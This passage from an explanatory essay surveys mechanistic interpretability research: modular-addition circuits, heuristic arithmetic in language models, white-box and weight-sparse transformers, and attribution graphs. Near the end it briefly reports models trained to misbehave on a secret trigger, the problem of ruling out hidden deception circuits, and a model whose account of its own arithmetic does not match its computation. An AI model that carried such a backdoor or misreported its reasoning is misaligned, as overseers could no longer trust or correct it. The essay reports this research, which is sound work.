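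These failures fit their hypothesis but could have other explanations. A model could have one procedure for addition and sometimes fail to apply it, or misread the question before adding. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues say this might mean either that the model had unified its methods or that it had patched one more case. Outputs alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

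The skull network was also under much less pressure to reuse anything. It had to reproduce a single picture and saw every pixel during training, so it had no new cases to handle. A language model must handle sentences it has never seen, and storing a separate method for each setting would use up weights needed for other things. People also gave the Picbreeder network an advantage by repeatedly choosing parents whose altered copies looked interesting, which favours networks that change in orderly ways. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among models that do many tasks well, so a difference between two networks that draw the same skull doesn't contradict them.

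Still, as with Wolfram's grids of cells, training did not find an orderly solution that the architecture could represent. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it eventually represents their symmetry once instead of separately for each side. This would test whether more varied data can fix the problem, although they expect the problem to persist on subjects where data are scarce.

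Similarity measures can't answer this question for large models, because they compare how networks arrange their inputs, not how the networks compute that arrangement. The two skull networks would score a perfect 1 at their last layer, where their outputs are the same. Finding that two models place the same inputs near each other may help researchers match concepts between them, but the researchers would still have to check whether an explanation of one model's mechanism holds in the other.

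## Whether people can read the mechanisms that training produces

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, so understanding how a model works requires examining its weights and internal activity. Researchers have had the most success with small networks that learn a single mathematical task. As tasks become broader, explanations cover less of what a model does, and it is unclear how much of this is due to the models and how much to the tools used to study them.

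### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example is a small transformer that adds numbers as on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how it does this.

The network represents numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding them gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock.

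The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores each number's position on the circle, as a distance to the right of the centre (the sine) and a distance above it (the cosine). These are −1 and 0 for 9, and 0.5 and −0.866 for 5. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

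This is the position of 2 o'clock. To read off the answer, the network scores every hour by the cosine of the angle between that hour and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and the opposite hour, 8, scores −1.

That is a narrow lead, and with 113 numbers the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, and the numbers advance around each at a different speed. In the 12-hour example, if each hour also moves 150° around a second circle, 1 and 3 score −0.87 there. They each total 0 over both circles, while 2 totals 2. The closest wrong answers are now 12 and 4, which each total 1.

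Nanda and colleagues found three pieces of evidence for this account. Activity throughout the network rises and falls in regular waves as the inputs increase. A formula containing only the five speeds accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores the network gives possible answers. When they replaced 433 of the network's 512 units with simple formulas that each used one speed, the network's accuracy didn't change.

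The best evidence comes from removing parts of the output. Removing any of the five waves made the network's loss much worse, but keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so the waves in the explanation work better alone than the network's full output does. The explanation still had a gap. To describe how the units multiply sines and cosines, the researchers fitted formulas to the network's behaviour on every input, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* objected to this.

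The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and at first quickly memorised them, while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to get the other sums right, a pattern that researchers call *grokking*. The circular mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400, and the sudden improvement came when the network discarded what it had memorised. A simple penalty on large weights drove this change to a mechanism that people can read, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never generalised.

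### Clock and pizza

A slightly different network can solve the same problem in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some of the transformers used the method above, which the researchers call the clock, and others used a method they call the pizza.

A pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then averages their positions. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on a clock. The point halfway between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1 o'clock, and doubling 1 also gives 2. The network therefore has to treat the directions of 1 and 7 as the same answer, like two opposite slices of a pizza. It can work out which pair of slices a point falls in using only absolute values, which are easy to make from ReLU units.

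This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The average position of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is that of 8 and 2, although the sums are 12 and 10. No two numbers on a 59-hour clock are exactly opposite, but some come close, and their averages are hard to tell apart. Several circles can compensate for one another's weaknesses. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

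The weak spot also helped Zhong and colleagues identify the method. The pizza network gave correct answers higher scores when the two inputs were close together on a circle, which the clock method doesn't predict. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

Which method a network learns depends partly on its architecture. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, and attention makes multiplication easy. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found a sharp boundary between clock networks and pizza networks. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock method.

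Most of the networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Even for a task that can be stated in one line, training does not reliably produce a method that people already know.

The methods may still have something in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem shows how remainders that each only narrow down a number can together identify it exactly. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. On this account, each circle gives rough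 information about the sum, and the network combines the information from all the circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition in a very different kind of network, which generates a picture of the answer.

How clear a network's method looks can depend on the tools researchers use to analyse it. Earlier work found that networks trained to do multiplication on a clock seemed to use waves of every speed, which suggested a much messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mess came from analysing the network using waves that suit addition.

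The network turns multiplication into addition, as a table of logarithms does. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 (the second power) by 6 (the third), we add the exponents and get the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock. Once the researchers listed the numbers by exponent, the network's mechanism looked as tidy as the one for addition. Rearranging might likewise be enough to make some of Wolfram's irregular grids look tidy.

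### Arithmetic in language models

Language models also learn arithmetic, but as a tiny part of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models with 6 billion to 70 billion weights solve problems such as 226 − 68. To find which components matter, they replaced a component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed.

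When Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the problem, and the ordinary units in the second half of the network then produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on the researchers' measure. Only about 200 units (1.5%) were needed in each of those later layers.

Most of these units follow crude rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a more likely answer. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. One rule can't single out an answer, but several together can. Suppose one unit makes numbers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178,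 and only 158 fits the third. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

An automated procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule. The researchers then switched off the units for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules still favoured the right answer, so the model didn't fail completely.

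This method also fails in ways that a proper algorithm would not. Nikankin and colleagues found that the model had more relevant rules, on average, for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, though they had suspected it had too few. In the failed cases, the units favoured the right answer a little less strongly.

The account has limits. The researchers chose the types of rule themselves, and counted a unit as following a rule if the two overlapped by at least 60%. These models process each number up to some limit (1,000 in the 8-billion-weight Llama) as a single token, so they can't work digit by digit as children do on paper. Models that process digits separately may use another method.

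The language model, like the clock network, combines several weak clues, so the contrast between them is also less sharp than it first appears. But one formula with five speeds generates all of the clock network's clues, while the language model's have to be listed. Each of the four operations has 3,200 important units, and about 45% of them matter for only one operation. People can read such an explanation piece by piece, but it is not compact, much as Minsky would have expected.

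The two kinds of network were also trained very differently. The clock network saw the same few thousand sums thousands of times, with a penalty that favored a more economical method. Pythia is a language model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. In those copies, the rules built up gradually, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. We can't tell from this whether longer training on arithmetic would have produced a tidier method.

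### A transformer derived from one objective

Instead of hoping that training will produce a readable mechanism, engineers can try to design a network whose layers have a known purpose. Yi Ma, one of the researchers who proposed parsimony and self-consistency as principles of intelligence, took this approach with Yaodong Yu and other colleagues in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). They derived a transformer called CRATE from a single goal, which is to maximise

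R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

Here Z is the network's representation of an image divided into patches. R(Z) estimates the number of bits needed to record Z to a fixed precision. Rᶜ(Z; U) estimates the number needed if the patch representations lie close to a few simple, lower-dimensional spaces, U, which the network learns. ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z, and λ sets the penalty for each one. A good representation therefore spreads different things apart, arranges similar things in simple groups and has few nonzero entries.

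Each layer is supposed to improve this score in two steps. An attention step moves the patches closer to the simple spaces, which lowers Rᶜ. The second step re-expresses the result using a learned dictionary of patterns, subtracts a small amount from every entry and sets negative entries to zero. If the subtraction is 0.2, for example, entries of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.3 become 0.7, 0 and 0.

CRATE works fairly well. On ImageNet, a version with 22.8 million weights reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer of about the same size. But more than tripling the number of weights raised CRATE's accuracy to only 71.3%. A 2024 successor, CRATE-α, reached 85.1% with a larger training set and several changes to the second step.

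It is less clear whether the layers behave as derived. Yu and colleagues measured trained networks and found that the representation mostly became more compressed and sparser from layer to layer. However, the attention step only approximates the step that would lower Rᶜ. Let x be the squared size of the representation in one direction, in suitable units. The exact step shrinks the representation in that direction in proportion to 1/(1 + x), which the derivation replaces with 1 − x. The two values are close when x is 0.1 (0.91 and 0.90), but when x is 3 they are 0.25 and −2, so the approximate step stretches the representation in that direction instead of compressing it.

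In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024), Yunzhe Hu, Difan Zou and Dong Xu argued that the approximations can work against the intended compression. But across many variants of the network, the objective predicted performance on new images better than several rival measures did, so it seems to capture something useful.

Even if every layer followed the derivation exactly, people would know only what kind of operation each layer performs. They would still have to find out what the learned spaces and dictionary correspond to.

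### Networks with few connections

Engineers can also simplify the trained model itself by removing most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code this way. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each unit then has so few connections that the network can't easily spread a concept across many units.

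Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its loss on the task below a fixed level, freezing each removed part at its average activity. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

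The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, so that the model closes the quotation with the matching mark.

The researchers could test their understanding on a circuit for nested lists. In Python, a list opens and closes with square brackets, so a list within a list needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

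Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, so the model should wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then observed it in the full model. They also made the model wrongly close two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Long lists caused the same failure in ordinary models of similar ability, so the circuit probably isn't specific to sparse networks.

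This is good evidence that the explanation is right, because it correctly predicted behaviour that the researchers had not used to find it. But they chose which circuits to study closely based on which looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things.

Readability also trades off against capability. For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the whole network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas modern language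 models have billions. They don't expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

They suggest two ways around this. One is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for circuits that might also occur in larger systems. The other is to train a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each network's activity into the other's. In an early test, they altered the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. A bridged network could focus on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything the model does.

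The researchers also admit that capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture. In that case, sparse training would produce either a weak model or an enormous circuit.

### One weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else in other texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text this changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 small programs, each meant to specify where the weight mattered.

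To test a program, they restored the weight only at the places in the text that the program picked out, and separately only in the rest of the text. A program passes if restoring the weight at the chosen places recovers at least 75% of the effect of removing it, and restoring it in the rest recovers at most 25%. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it at the chosen places reduces the rise to 0.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only in the rest of the text reduces the rise to 0.009, that recovers 10%, so the program passes. The program also can't pick out more than half of the text, since otherwise it could pass by choosing nearly everything.

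The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably on ten more pieces of text. Gao's model processes Python, and the two story models have the same architecture.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
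| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and the gap between sparse and ordinary models is larger under the strict test. The programs did best on the weights that matter most, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed reliably. Many descriptions that seemed to fit an ordinary network failed on new text, so an explanation may be wrong if researchers check it only against the examples they used to devise it.

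Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. Some might have two or three uses, which a longer program could list, and others have effects too small to measure well. Even a reliable description specifies only *when* a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Large models

Nobody can yet study a leading language model this thoroughly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The main attempt to explain how large models answer ordinary prompts uses *attribution graphs*, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025.

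In one method, researchers train a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate a model's ordinary layers. They then trace which features influenced one another and the answer for a single prompt. The resulting diagram includes extra entries for whatever the imitation gets wrong, and a person can simplify it by grouping related features.

The researchers applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped to produce "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". So the model was using Texas as an intermediate step, not just recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

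For 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. These paths resemble the overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models. But when the researchers asked how the model had got the answer, the model's explanation was that it added the digits in columns and carried the 1. That explanation doesn't match the paths in the graph, which illustrates the problem with Fortnow's suggestion that we ask AI systems to explain themselves.

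Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the cases they published were selected from the successes. Even a successful graph leaves out much of the model's computation on that prompt. Gao and colleagues note that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend to the words they do. The connections between features are also so noisy that researchers need a separate graph for each prompt, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the model as a whole.

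A more basic worry is that the graph describes the imitation rather than the original model, so a circuit it shows might not exist in the original. Experiments like the one with California reduce this worry only for the features they change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field. They expect it to become more serious as researchers rely more on such imitations.

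Computing time is another obstacle. According to Barez and colleagues, training the imitation for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processing on graphics chips. Many recent models also divide their layers into "experts", sometimes 256 or more, and send each token through only a few of them. If a researcher changes the activity in one layer, later layers may send tokens through different experts, which makes it hard to tell what the change itself did.

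These gaps matter most when someone wants to show that a model lacks something. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%, and in practice nobody knows how to measure the share an analysis has covered. They recommend narrower claims, for example that no deception circuit appeared among the 10% of connections with the most influence.

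A partial explanation can be enough for a more limited purpose. Researchers have trained models to behave badly only when they see a secret trigger. Ordinary testing can miss this behaviour, but other researchers have detected it from the models' internal activity. Another method, PISCES, finds features related to a dangerous subject and edits the weights that produce them. Barez and colleagues report that it reduces a model's accuracy on the subject to near chance while preserving its general abilities. Neither result required understanding the whole model. However, a detector or an edit that works in tests can fail without warning on unfamiliar inputs.

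Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers have learned to find meaningful features and some circuits, but still can't fully explain many behaviours or easily apply their methods to the largest models. They also consider it largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. For example, the review cites one comparison of AI agents that investigate other models, either by studying their internal activity or just by asking questions and reading the answers. Current tools for reading internal activity gave the agents no clear advantage.
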